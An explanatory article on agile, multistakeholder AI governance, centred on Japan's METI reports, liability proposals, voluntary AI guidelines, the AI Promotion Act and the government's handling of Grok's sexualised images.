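# Agile governance: iterative, multistakeholder regulation of AI and its critics

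## What agile governance means

Agile governance is an approach to regulation in which governments, companies and citizens keep revising the rules for a technology, and the aims behind those rules, as the technology and its surroundings change. The most detailed version comes from Japan, where an expert group at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has worked on it since 2019 as a way to govern artificial intelligence (AI), self-driving vehicles, drones and other digital systems.

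Agile governance is a response to technology changing faster than law. A legislature may need years to pass or amend a statute, and the statute may no longer fit the technology by then. In 2021, METI gave the example of self-driving cars. Existing law defined a driver as a "person", and countries had not agreed on whether a driving system could count as one or who should be held responsible for a crash. Software that learns from data adds to the difficulty because even its makers cannot fully predict what it will do. In his preface to METI's *Governance Innovation* (2020), Noriyuki Yanagawa, the University of Tokyo economist who chairs the expert group, suggested that Japan revises its laws slowly, possibly because the people who write them are so intent on avoiding mistakes.

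Society 5.0 is the Japanese government's vision of a human-centred society that joins digital and physical systems. It is numbered fifth because it follows hunter-gatherer, farming, industrial and information societies. Japanese policy also uses the term cyber-physical system for one in which software analyses data from the physical world and acts on that world, as a self-driving car does. For a regulator, the important change is that a person may no longer make the decision. In the information society, as METI explains, a bank kept loan histories as data but a person decided whether to lend, whereas in Society 5.0 the bank's system can reject an applicant without human review.

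Lawyers distinguish hard law (binding rules such as statutes and regulations) from soft law (guidelines, standards, codes of conduct and similar rules without legal force). Much of the argument about agile governance concerns how much soft law can achieve.

### Where the idea came from

The name comes from software engineering, where agile programmers build, test and revise a product in short rounds because they expect its requirements to change. The World Economic Forum (2018), an organisation that promotes cooperation between business and government, applied the word to public policy in January 2018, when it announced an initiative on agile governance. Its white paper *Agile Governance* (2018), published that April, defines the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" in which governments are no longer the only policymakers. This definition lists desirable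 qualities but gives governments no procedure to follow.

In June 2019 the trade and digital ministers of the G20, the group of large economies, met in Japan and adopted a statement with a passage under the title "Governance Innovation". As METI quotes it, they promised innovation-friendly policies and undertook to look for barriers to innovation that they could remove. METI's group then supplied what the ministers had left out. Its first report, of July 2020, contains sixteen proposals. Among other things it asks the government to write laws around goals instead of detailed duties, to draw up guidelines with companies and users, to review laws frequently against data, and to oblige or encourage companies to disclose how they operate. The second report, of July 2021, brought in the name "agile governance" and the cycle described below. The third, which METI released in August 2022, explains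 how to run the cycle and what would induce companies to take part. (A fourth, of 2025, deals largely with liability, the subject of the next section.)

The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), a toolkit for regulators, says governments should move from "regulate-and-forget" to "adapt-and-learn". The same slogan appears in 2021 guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries.

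That guidance accompanies the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021), which ministers adopted on 6 October and which is not legally binding. The ministers asked governments to assess their regulations repeatedly and flexibly, and to consult citizens, start-ups and small firms from early on. They also asked for cooperation between agencies and across borders, systematic scanning for emerging technologies, rules that focus on outcomes, supervised experiments, and enforcement that makes better use of data. A committee was to report on the results by October 2026.

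The OECD text is more guarded than the Japanese reports, endorsing non-binding approaches only where governments can properly monitor the outcomes. The OECD's *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* goes further, stating that such approaches "should not become a default option" and that governments that use them should define credible sanctions for misconduct. It also acknowledges that flexible rules leave officials more discretion, and that case-by-case decisions can reduce predictability, legal protection and stability.

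The OECD and METI use similar terms, but their proposals have less in common. The OECD wants governments to become better regulators. METI wants the state to stop handling rule-making, monitoring and enforcement alone, and it also applies the idea to company boards, markets and neighbourhoods. In a footnote to its third report, METI distinguishes a narrow sense of agile governance, which covers only the regulatory process, from the broad sense it prefers. The OECD's version is close to the narrow one. The difference matters when politicians use the term, because a promise to review regulations more often commits a government to far less than METI's scheme does.

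### The model METI wants to replace

In what METI calls the traditional model, the government sorts businesses by industry, imposes the same detailed duties on every firm in an industry, monitors whether they comply, and punishes those that do not. According to the first report, this did work when society changed slowly, people collected the monitoring data and made all the decisions, and business mostly stayed inside national borders.

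METI argues that each condition is now failing. Detailed duties go out of date. An inspector who visits once a year cannot follow a system that changes continuously, and the company knows far more about it than the inspector does. When an AI system's decision or the interaction of several systems causes an accident, nobody may be able to identify who is responsible. A national regulator has limited power over a service that operates from abroad. The third report adds that the division of government into ministries is also a problem. A travel app that combines trains, buses and taxis also needs payment, communications and personal data, which different ministries handle.

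METI's remedy is goal-based regulation, in which the law sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. For example, a goal-based law would require a vehicle to stop within a certain distance, where a rule-based law might require a brake pedal. Guidelines help firms, particularly small ones, work out how to satisfy the law. Firms must "comply and explain", which means meeting the goal and explaining publicly how they do so.

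The contrast is somewhat overdrawn. Laws do change, and METI itself cites a Thomson Reuters count of 56,624 changes to laws and regulations worldwide in 2019, or 217 per business day. Yanagawa points out in the first report that companies have long known more than their regulators, and that international banking rules already work on that premise. METI would also keep detailed legal rules for some systems, such as nuclear power plants. A narrower and more defensible complaint is that detailed duties suit fast-changing products badly when the officials writing them know less than the firms do.

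### The cycle and its two loops

METI proposes a six-step cycle in place of fixed rules. Anyone who governs a system can run the cycle, whether a ministry, a company or a local community.

1. Analyse the conditions in which the system works and the risks that follow from them.
2. Set goals: the benefits to pursue and the level of risk that the people affected can accept.
3. Design the system, which includes the technology, the organisation around it and the rules.
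4. Operate and monitor it, if possible with real-time data, and tell those affected about the goals, risks, results and remedies.
5. Evaluate whether the system meets its goals.
6. Improve it.

METI's diagram shows two loops for improvement. If the system misses its goals, the inner loop leads back to step 3, and the designers change the system. If conditions have changed, the outer loop leads back to step 1, and the goals are reconsidered. METI notes that the inner loop is much the same as "plan, do, check, act", which many companies already use to improve their processes. METI adds the outer loop and the duty to account to outsiders.

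In a hypothetical example, a company wants to run delivery robots on a city's pavements. A national statute requires that the robots not endanger pedestrians but doesn't specify how to achieve this. The company surveys the pavements, finds narrow stretches near two schools, and talks to residents, including blind people who worry about silent machines. It sets a target of at most one collision per 10,000 deliveries. It designs the service to include a speed cap in the software, remote operators who can stop a robot, insurance and a complaints line. Once the service starts, the company publishes its collision count every month.

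After three months the count is four per 10,000, and most collisions happen at blind corners. The goal still makes sense but the system has missed it, so the inner loop applies. The company slows the robots at corners and adds a warning sound, and the count falls below one per 10,000.

Then five competitors arrive. Every firm meets the collision target, but with eight hundred robots on the streets, wheelchair users cannot get past, and the robots' cameras film most of the city centre. The firms could keep checking against the collision target for years without finding either problem. This calls for the outer loop, in which the city, the firms and the residents return to the analysis of conditions, add goals for clear passage and privacy, and redesign the service to meet them, perhaps with a limit on robots per street and a deadline for deleting footage. If some firms refuse the limit, the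 city may have to pass an ordinance, so the outer loop can lead to harder law as well as softer law.

A company that keeps missing its target could abuse the scheme by announcing that conditions have changed and lowering the target. METI's design offers two protections. Outsiders take part in the evaluation, and METI distinguishes the goals that companies choose for themselves, such as the collision target in the illustration, from the minimum goals that the law sets for everyone, which companies cannot revise. Both protections depend on outsiders having enough information to object.

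Different parts of the cycle move at different speeds. A round of agile software development usually takes between a week and a month, and METI expects governance to generally take longer. METI also arranges goals in a hierarchy, in which constitutional values develop over long periods of public deliberation, while the rules for a particular drone service can change quickly.

### Participants and layers

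By the third report METI had reduced the model to three defining features: many participants, repeated revision and several layers.

Companies are the central participants because they build the systems and hold most of the information. METI wants them to turn from "rule-taker" to "rule-maker". The government becomes a facilitator that brings the parties together and designs incentives, and individuals and communities contribute their own values and judgements. The public's role is the least secure. METI admits that public comments on Japanese policy have had too little effect, and that ordinary people have limited influence over companies as shareholders or customers. It can cite some experiments, such as the agreement Kakogawa signed in October 2020, which made it the first city in Japan to introduce Decidim, a free online tool for residents to discuss policy.

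METI uses the word "layers" in two ways. Its second report describes five overlapping kinds of governance: by companies, by regulation, through public infrastructure, through markets, and by individuals and communities. The third report focuses more on shared foundations, such as a common digital identity or payment system, that many services can rely on without each having to check the others from scratch.

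Someone has to decide which mechanism should handle what, a task METI calls "governance of governance". In its sample arrangement, the law sets the level of the goal, companies choose the means, customers and communities continually rate what the companies do, and public and private bodies jointly build shared infrastructure. Higher risk justifies more law, down to detailed rules, but METI thinks it may often be better to leave low-risk technologies unregulated and let the market decide. This division of labour goes through the same six steps as everything else. METI is less clear about who should lead this process. The second report calls for specialised public agencies open to experts and other interested parties, whereas the third expects businesses to help lead the discussion, though neutrally. How neutral businesses could be is part of the later dispute over whether agile governance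 amounts to deregulation.

The whole structure is meant to serve three aims, which METI distinguishes by preposition:

- Governance *for* innovation removes legal obstacles to new services. Japanese hotel law, for example, left the status of people who rent out rooms in their homes unclear until a separate statute made the practice explicitly legal in 2018.
- Governance *of* innovation controls the risks. In 2019 IBM released a set of a million face images for research, with photographs from the website Flickr. Some of the site's users objected that they had never consented. IBM replied that it had used only images under open licences, and METI concludes that a legal basis was not enough.
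- Governance *by* innovation uses technology to do the governing. Japanese plants that handle high-pressure gas must normally shut down once a year for inspection. Since 2017, plants with suitable sensors and advanced risk management can run for up to eight years without a shutdown.

METI acknowledges that the first two aims conflict, because fewer rules leave new risks uncontrolled and more rules slow innovation. It hopes that better data and shared responsibility will ease the conflict. The gas plants are an encouraging but easy case, since engineers broadly agree on what a safe plant is, while people agree much less about what counts as fair or private.

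### Soft law, self-regulation and sandboxes

Agile governance is distinct from soft law, although METI relies heavily on guidelines and on companies. "Soft" describes the legal force of a rule, while "agile" describes how people revise it. A voluntary code is soft law, but it isn't agile if the industry body that adopted it leaves it unchanged for ten years. A binding statute can be agile. Under Japan's law on the transparency of digital platforms, in effect since 2021, large platforms must disclose their trading terms and submit a self-assessment. The minister then reviews their conduct, hears from consumers, business partners and academics, and publishes the result. METI expects these reviews to lead the government to keep revising its own ordinances and guidelines. The OECD recommends writing review requirements into regulations.

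METI's second report acknowledges that guidelines, though easier to revise than statutes, do not fundamentally solve the problem of speed and can hold back innovation if they become binding in practice. The group still leans towards them. In the same report, Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University and a member of the group, predicts that soft law will do more than hard law to protect rights in Society 5.0. Japan's AI policy, including the AI Promotion Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process, has also leaned towards soft law.

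Self-regulation gives an industry the power to write its own rules and judge its own compliance. METI instead describes "co-regulation", in which the law sets minimum goals, companies choose how to meet them, and others evaluate the outcome. Without the legal goals and outside evaluation, this would be self-regulation, even if the parties met more often. The OECD would allow voluntary arrangements only where the interests of business and government are sufficiently aligned, a condition that is hard to meet when a product makes money by creating risks for other people.

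A regulatory sandbox is narrower than any of these. It gives a firm a limited exemption from certain rules so that it can test a product under supervision. Japan opened one in 2018 that covers all fields of law, whereas many other countries restrict theirs to finance, and by November 2019 it had certified 13 projects. In the agile cycle, a sandbox is one source of evidence for evaluation. METI lists it beside a scheme that tells a company in advance whether a regulation applies to its plans and another that grants exceptions company by company. A sandbox is part of agile governance when regulators use its results to revise the general rule.

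## Who answers for harm when rules are not fixed in advance

METI's cycle lets companies choose their own controls. Some of those controls will fail, and people will be hurt. METI's fourth report, *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), is mostly about who should pay for that harm and whom the state should punish. Its proposals are options that a study group discussed, and Japan has not enacted them.

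Under present Japanese law, two kinds of liability cover most injuries involving AI. Under negligence, people must pay for harm that they could have foreseen and had a duty to avoid. Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. Product liability applies only to physical goods, so software counts only when it is part of one, such as a robot or a car. METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (*ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, 2026) explains how this law applies to AI and creates no new rules.

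### The driver and the machine

The fourth report's main example is an accident involving a mostly automated machine that a person supervises, such as a car that steers and changes speed by itself but needs a driver to watch the road. The machine does something unexpected, the driver fails to correct it, and someone is injured. Under present law, the driver's responsibility is considered first. In March 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted a man who had become very sleepy while driving on an expressway with the assistance system running, just before a fatal crash. METI reads the judgment as requiring him to keep control of the car whether or not the system was on.

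METI doubts that such punishments prevent accidents. It cites research suggesting that people pay less attention when they share a task with an autonomous machine, and that even trained airport inspectors may miss dangerous items when these are rare enough. Errors become rarer as machines improve, so a stricter licence may not help either. At an October 2025 meeting of a later panel on civil liability, summarised in METI's *第 2 回 AI 利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), a participant concluded from this that if an AI is accurate enough, a user who misses one of its errors should not automatically count as negligent.

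METI also sees a problem with holding the manufacturer liable for all harm. Engineers do not yet know which designs keep a driver attentive, a design that looks promising now may turn out to be harmful, and fear of unlimited liability may keep companies out of the market.

This is a good argument against blaming the driver but a weaker one against rules, because a manufacturer chooses whether to sell a system that needs more attention than people can give. A regulator could forbid such sales, or require the car to check that the driver is awake, without knowing the best design.

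### The argument against fixed rules

METI argues for setting shared goals and letting companies design their own controls. It reasons that nobody can specify correct conduct in advance for complex, changing systems, that companies know more about those systems than the state does, and that a uniform rule fits badly when the systems differ.

Whether anyone can specify correct conduct in advance depends on the task. Singapore has done so for building inspections, according to *ルールと技術の統合的運用としての「法」* (KILAP, 2026), by researchers at a law and policy centre at Kyoto University. Buildings at least 20 years old need a façade inspection every seven years. Inspectors may use AI to look for damage in drone photographs. The AI must find at least 60 per cent of each type of defect and 75 per cent on average, and it must anonymise every person and vehicle. An assessor tests it before use and again after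 any modification. This works because officials can list the defects, standardise the photographs and express the pass mark as a number. KILAP argues that the method would not carry over directly to self-driving cars or generative AI, which face a practically unlimited range of situations.

People often make the stronger claim that law always trails technology. A participant said so at the study group's February 2023 meeting, according to the minutes (METI, *Society5.0 における新たなガバナンスモデル検討会 第 19 回 議事録*, 2023). Some legal scholars dispute it. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses divided the complaint into separate problems, such as doubt about how an old rule applies and rules that have lost their purpose, and pointed out that existing law often covers a new technology without trouble.

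Japanese case law on cash machines fits her view. When a thief withdraws money from a machine, there is no clerk whose carelessness a judge can assess, so in 2003 the Supreme Court looked at the whole system. To be free of fault, the bank had to have taken care to keep unauthorised users out as far as possible, both in how it set up its machines and in how it managed them. The panel behind the 2026 guidance, chaired by the law professor Tadashi Otsuka, suggests judging companies that rely on autonomous AI in a similar way, by asking whether they built and ran the whole process reasonably. Judges can therefore apply a general duty to new machines without waiting for a statute. However, METI notes that case law usually takes a long time to settle such questions, and that uncertainty about liability already makes some businesses hesitate to develop or adopt AI.

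A state that lacks information can require companies to disclose it. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, companies responsible for self-driving cars must report data on how the cars perform and on incidents. Giving false safety information or withholding it is a crime, and prosecutors can charge individual managers as well as the company. Those who took reasonable precautions and exercised due care have a defence. KILAP recommends a similar arrangement for Japan. The state may not fully understand the data it receives, so the British approach still leaves companies to propose how they will demonstrate safety in the conditions where their cars will drive. The state's lack of information is still as good a reason for compulsory disclosure as for delegation.

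Uniform rules also tell inexperienced firms what to do, a benefit that METI's argument leaves out. By the end of 2025, Japan had reviewed more than 8,000 rules with requirements such as visual inspection or permanent on-site staff. Most of the revised rules let a business choose its technology without stating how well the technology must perform. KILAP finds this convenient for companies that can judge risks and a possible obstacle for those that cannot. METI's guidelines would help, but a guideline detailed enough for an inexperienced firm begins to resemble the uniform rule it replaced.

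The case for letting companies design their own controls is therefore strongest for systems like self-driving cars. Even there, it doesn't follow that a company should judge whether its own controls were good enough, and METI's liability scheme is meant to avoid that.

### Strict liability and insurance

Under strict liability, the companies that develop, supply or operate a system compensate people for the harm it causes, whatever the reason. They pay even if the harm came from an interaction with somebody else's system. METI expects this to make them look for sensible precautions without a court or ministry having to prescribe any. They would also have a reason to talk to the makers of connected systems, since they might share the compensation. METI leaves for later how to divide it.

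Suppose an accident costing ¥1,000 million has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and a ¥30 million precaution would halve that chance. A company that can pay in full expects to pay an average of ¥100 million in compensation without the precaution and ¥50 million with it. It saves ¥50 million by spending ¥30 million, so it takes the precaution. It can add the remaining cost to its prices, and if customers still buy the product, METI takes this as a sign that the product is worth its risks.

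Now suppose the company has only ¥200 million in assets. It can't lose more than that, so taking the precaution lowers its expected payment from ¥20 million to ¥10 million. The company has no financial reason to spend ¥30 million to save ¥10 million, although the precaution would still be worthwhile for society. If the accident happens, the victims go largely unpaid.

This is why the scheme needs insurance. Leaving aside its own costs and profit, an insurer covering the full loss would charge roughly ¥100 million without the precaution and ¥50 million with it. Once insured, the small company has the same reason as the large one to spend ¥30 million on the precaution. But going uninsured costs the small company only ¥20 million on average, so it wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, and the insurance would probably have to be compulsory.

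The insurer must also be able to tell whether the company took the precaution, or the premium will be the same either way and the incentive will disappear. METI suggests that insurers could compare accident rates for well-understood risks and use live monitoring data for others, much as some car insurers adjust premiums to how people drive. It also argues that Japanese companies, including large listed ones, are cautious and without insurance might respond to strict liability by offering too few new products.

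### Risks that nobody recognised

A company can't price or prevent a risk that it doesn't know about. METI therefore limits strict liability to recognised risks, including those for which nobody has yet found a remedy. For an unrecognised risk, the company is liable unless it can prove that it searched properly and still could not have found the risk.

In the driver example, people's tendency to stop paying attention is a recognised risk with no established remedy. The manufacturer would generally have to compensate the victim, and nobody would need to decide whether it had chosen the right interface.

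Victims of exempt harm would turn to a collective compensation system. Ordinary insurance is poorly suited to this because there are no statistics on risks that nobody has recognised, and one hidden flaw could cause many accidents at once. METI suggests that private insurers cover what they can, with the state either reinsuring part of the loss, as it does for earthquakes, or paying compensation directly. Taxpayers or other companies would then bear some of the cost of a company's experiment, which METI thinks is necessary for people to accept these systems.

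### The difference from negligence

An exemption for companies that searched properly looks a lot like a negligence rule, but METI distinguishes the two by separating three tasks: searching for risks, predicting the harm they might cause, and taking measures against it. In a negligence case, the court starts from the accident and judges all three, whereas under METI's scheme outsiders judge only the search. The company decides how to handle the other two and pays for any harm from a recognised risk, however sensible its decisions were.

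In the worked example, a court that knew all the figures would probably call it negligent to omit the ¥30 million precaution, so a solvent company would take it under either negligence or strict liability. The precaution still leaves a 5 per cent chance of an accident. If one happens, the victims of a careful company bear the loss under negligence, while under strict liability the company pays. If the company puts twice as many machines on the road, its expected compensation under strict liability doubles, whereas a negligence court mainly asks how carefully it ran them. Because strict liability requires no finding of fault, METI hopes that paying compensation will no longer suggest blame.

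METI's claim that the scheme avoids the limits of courts is less convincing. At the February 2023 meeting, a member objected that somebody must still decide whether a system caused the harm, and that this dispute would end up in the same courts with the same lack of information. The member said the real difference lies in the nature and grounds of the liability. According to METI's record, another participant replied that experts and recorded data would help settle the question, but accepted that people could still go to court over the answer.

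Present law has also moved some way towards the exemption. Under the 2026 guidance, following the government's AI guidelines does not settle whether a company was negligent. But if the company investigated risks in line with those guidelines and an unusual, hard-to-foresee risk caused the accident, METI expects the investigation to count in its favour. The fourth report would add automatic payment for harm from recognised risks and require the company to prove that it had searched for risks well enough.

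### Certifiers and prosecutors

METI gives independent certifiers and standards bodies the job of defining a proper search, and their standards would determine whether a company qualifies for the exemption. Because software changes so often, METI also wants certifiers to approve organisations and their processes as well as individual products. It says certifiers need expertise and independence, but leaves open whether an industry association or a public body should pay them.

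The scheme has a large gap. METI doubts that courts know enough to decide what precautions a company should take. A certifier deciding how hard a company should look for risks faces much the same problem, and the people best able to advise it are employed by the companies that want the exemption. If they write a lenient standard, the cost of accidents shifts from their employers to the compensation fund. Independent members, public funding and a right for victims to challenge the standard would reduce this danger.

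The exemption also gives companies an incentive to stop looking for risks once they have met the standard. If a company searches further and finds a risk, it must pay for harm that others would otherwise have paid for.

METI concentrates on a cruder form of the problem, in which a company knows about a risk and lies. It suggests deterring this with deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors suspend charges if a company admits the facts, cooperates, compensates victims, pays a penalty and reforms itself. A company that explains an accident honestly could escape conviction, while one that conceals what it knew could face a penalty severe enough to drive it out of the business. In METI's view, the offence would lie less in causing the accident than in refusing to account for it and learn from it.

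The report sets demanding conditions for this to work. In the United States, the report's main model, the agreements depend on criminal laws that make companies easy to convict, enormous fines, confidentiality between companies and their lawyers, rewards for whistleblowers, and published guidelines for prosecutors. METI warns that copying the agreements without these conditions would fail. It points out that total American penalties for corporate crime have tended to rise since 2003, but this could reflect more crime or bigger companies as well as better enforcement, and it is little evidence of whether companies have become more honest.

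The report suggests that Japan would have to expose everyone connected with an accident to severe criminal liability. This is an odd result for a scheme that began with the worry that blame after accidents discourages innovation. METI acknowledges that many favour keeping the present system and that advocates of the change would first have to show that it is legitimate.

### Standards and code as law

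If private standards determine who pays for harm, and software determines what people can do, companies gain some of the power of lawmakers. METI would extend the rule of law to them, which it defines as consistent government by reasoned law, as opposed to the whims of rulers or plain force. Lawyers have traditionally applied this idea to the state, but METI argues that people are also subject to the systems companies build, so "law" should include standards, guidelines, algorithms and code. Whoever writes these would have to justify them with reasons that the people affected can accept, and revise them when those reasons fail.

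The wider definition of law would hold a company to account for its code as well as its contracts, but it could also give the authority of law to rules that no legislature has approved. At the 2023 meeting, one participant supported the definition but called it highly contentious. Another wrote in the chat that the group was already making this kind of law without the legislature just by discussing agile governance. According to METI, a colleague advised drafting the summary so that the argument would not seem to extend to the legislature.

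Agile governance also makes punishment less predictable. Traditionally, the state promises not to punish people who have broken no stated rule. METI instead offers a promise that those who sincerely practise agile governance will face no unexpected penalty. Sincerity is much harder to check in advance than compliance with a written rule, so a company could learn only after an accident that prosecutors think it fell short.

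METI concedes that it is difficult to decide which stakeholders to include, and that the democratic legitimacy of the whole approach depends on this choice. For example, a delivery company that consults shopkeepers but not wheelchair users may produce a well-reasoned standard that still allows the pavement to be blocked. METI says that people who were wrongly excluded should have a right to join the process from then on, and that courts should provide a remedy for the harm. With those protections in place, it says, a company may start with the participants it thinks appropriate and proceed quickly.

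This is a reasonable answer if people find out in time that a decision affects them and can afford to challenge it. METI worries that costs keep people out of court, and proposes online dispute resolution as a cheaper route. A remedy is worth less once a system is established, because judges may hesitate to order an expensive redesign. The people left out would also depend on courts that, according to METI, often lack the expertise to judge whether an algorithm is right.

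## Voluntary AI rules in Japan and the Hiroshima Process

METI's liability scheme is still a proposal, but the other half of agile governance, in which companies design and keep revising their own controls, has been part of Japanese AI policy since 2021. Two sets of guidelines for companies adopt METI's cycle, but some other documents that people call agile do not. The government's AI plan uses the name for a simpler routine, while the AI Promotion Act and the G7's Hiroshima Process allow for review without prescribing the cycle.

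### The 2021 decision against binding rules

METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) came from a separate group of 19 experts, including employees of Microsoft Japan, NTT Data and Panasonic and the heads of two consumer organisations. Governments and companies had already published many AI principles, and the group asked how a company could put ideas such as "fairness" and "transparency" into practice. The group borrowed the goal-based approach of METI's first *Governance Innovation* report, treating the principles as goals and letting companies choose how to meet them. But when members of one industry group tried to turn the principles into in-house rules, they found the gap between the two too wide and asked for practical guidance.

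The experts proposed guidelines without legal force and judged binding cross-sector requirements for AI "unnecessary at the moment". Industries such as cars and healthcare would keep their own rules. If the government later needed a binding rule, the group wanted it to cover a particular use of AI rather than the underlying technology. For example, face recognition that unlocks a phone raises different problems from cameras that watch a whole city, because phone owners know about the feature and can turn it off.

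The group gave two reasons for doing without binding rules. They are fair reasons not to regulate all AI alike, but weak grounds for rejecting cross-sector rules for dangerous uses. The first reason was industry opinion, taken largely from comments that companies had sent to the European Commission in 2020. Those companies did not want binding rules for every AI application, but by the group's own account, many accepted the idea of rules for high-risk uses if the Commission defined these carefully. The second reason was a government handbook to help consumers understand AI. Yet the group wrote in the same report that better-informed consumers cannot solve the problem alone, since they depend on companies for information. It cited a European survey in which 43 per cent of consumers felt they did not get enough.

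The group acknowledged that companies might have too little reason to follow voluntary guidelines, so it suggested giving those that did extra points when they bid for government contracts. It thought the government should monitor use of the guidelines only loosely, perhaps with a survey, and left enforcement for later discussion.

### How a company runs the cycle

METI published the first guidelines, *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0*, on 9 July 2021, the same day as the report. They included an appendix on carrying out agile governance, and Version 1.1 followed in January 2022. Some companies adopted the vocabulary of agile governance. In a discussion published by Hitachi Hyoron, Hitachi's journal, a director at Hitachi Consulting described Hitachi's AI controls in terms of METI's framework, with the company's own AI principles as the goals.

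The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had issued its own AI guidelines in 2017 and 2019, according to CSIS (2025), an American think tank. In April 2024 the two ministries merged the various texts into the AI Guidelines for Business, which cover companies that develop AI, provide it to others or use it in their work. The guidelines recommend agile governance by name. Monolith Law Office, a Japanese law firm, lists the same steps for it as in METI's cycle, from risk analysis to evaluation. An appendix sets out behavioural goals and practical examples for each company to adapt.

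Suppose a recruitment agency buys an AI system that ranks job applications. The agency first considers how the system could help or harm applicants, what they would find acceptable, and how much its own staff know about AI. It discovers that the system may mark down people who took time off to raise children, so it sets the goal that career breaks should not lower anyone's ranking. It then compares this goal with its current practice and finds that nobody checks the rankings. A recruiter starts to review a sample every week, and the agency agrees with the supplier on who will correct errors. Once the system is running, the agency keeps records and tells applicants that AI ranks them. Someone outside the team that designed the controls checks whether they work. A year later, the supplier adds an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, to email applicants and book interviews.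 The agency goes back to the risk analysis because the system can now do things that nobody considered the first time.

The agency can do all of this without anyone outside it approving the goal or seeing the results. Existing statutes, such as privacy laws, provide part of the legal minimum that METI's co-regulation requires, but the guidelines can only encourage the agency to seek outside opinions.

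The ministries issued Version 1.1 of the guidelines in March 2025 and Version 1.2 on 31 March 2026. Their *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026) explains the latest changes. AI agents and "physical AI", which controls machines such as robots, had brought new risks and more cases of harm, and the ministries' advisers wanted concrete examples of the risks and countermeasures. The advisers also worried that the text was becoming too long for small firms and local governments new to the subject. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that the aids under consideration include a draft user guide and a chatbot.

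The advisers' requests show how hard it is to keep such guidelines general. At a March 2026 meeting recorded by METI, a participant complained that one passage on security told companies only to take reasonable measures for the current state of technology, and asked for specific ones, such as running AI in a confined environment. Others asked for fail-safe designs for robots and a basic account of where an AI agent's responsibility ends and a person's begins. According to the 日本時事新聞 news report *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026), work began on 30 October 2026 on a further version, due in March 2027. It would set out separately for developers, providers and users how to limit an agent's permissions and stop it when it malfunctions. Each addition of this kind brings the guidelines a little closer to the checklist that companies feared in 2021 voluntary guidance would become.

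Yearly revision is good evidence that the government can keep soft law current, one of METI's main claims for it. There is less evidence about companies. Hitachi's account shows that a large company adopted the framework, and the ministries survey businesses about their use of the guidelines. To find out whether the guidelines prevent harm, the ministries would have to compare complaints or accidents at companies that run the cycle with those at similar companies that don't.

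### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The act took partial effect on 4 June and full effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). The Cabinet Office says Japan passed the law because it was behind in developing and using AI and because many of its people were anxious about the risks.

Most of the Act organises the government's own work. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, headed by the prime minister and including every minister, and requires a national plan and guidelines in line with international norms. The government can gather information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, investigate, and give companies guidance and advice. Companies must cooperate with government measures. *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers, finds that only one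 of the Act's 28 articles in substance addresses companies and that the Act contains no penalties. A company that ignores the advice therefore violates no order, although other laws, such as the criminal code, still apply to its conduct.

The Act has a review clause, under which the government takes further measures if necessary, but it doesn't require anyone to follow METI's cycle. Officials still call Japan's whole approach agile governance. The opening remarks at METI's March 2026 meeting described it as agile governance built on soft law and said it was attracting attention around the world.

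The day before the Act passed, a member of the Diet asked whether it could prevent people from using AI to make child pornography and intimate images of others. According to *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a guide to parliamentary debates from 国会まるごとナビ, the minister, Minoru Kiuchi, replied that existing law would apply first. If existing law could not easily deal with a case that might infringe people's rights, the government expected to investigate under Article 16 and then offer guidance, advice or information, but he set no deadline for removing an image.

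### Sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026, governments in several countries objected to sexualised images of real people that users were making with Grok, an AI service from Elon Musk's xAI that is available on the social network X. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that on 16 January the Japanese minister Kimi Onoda said the Cabinet Office had asked X to make immediate improvements and had received no response. Onoda said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve.

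xAI had in fact already changed the product. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing images of real people into revealing clothing, a restriction that applied to all users of X. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) attributes the change to widespread criticism, and the company had begun to limit image editing the week before. Japan was one of many critics, so this is weak evidence that a Japanese request can change a company's conduct. It is weaker still as evidence for the Act, because a minister can ask a company to fix a product without any statute. The minister's reference to legal measures also suggests that she did not expect advice alone to be enough if X held out.

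The example shows a limit of relying on companies to cooperate. The recruitment agency has customers and a reputation in Japan, and probably public contracts. A foreign platform may care much less about official advice from Tokyo, especially if it expects no consequences for not replying.

### Guidelines and plans under the Act

The Act requires guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, which the AI Strategy Headquarters adopted on 19 December 2025, and an AI Basic Plan, the first of which the Cabinet adopted on 23 December. The guidelines recommend an agile response to risk and measures proportionate to it. They have no more legal force than the AI Guidelines for Business, but One Asia Lawyers argues that companies should not ignore them, because the two sets of guidelines together cover what the Act leaves open.

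Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the government reviewed the plan after about six months because AI had advanced quickly. The government published a draft on 19 June 2026 and adopted the second plan on 14 July.

This speed left the public little time to comment. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the consultation had lasted less than a week, and asked for about a month. It had made a similar complaint about the December guidelines. If a federation with policy staff finds a week too short, a group of parents or disabled people has little chance of responding in time. METI's model promises both quick revision and broad participation, but here the government achieved quick revision by limiting participation.

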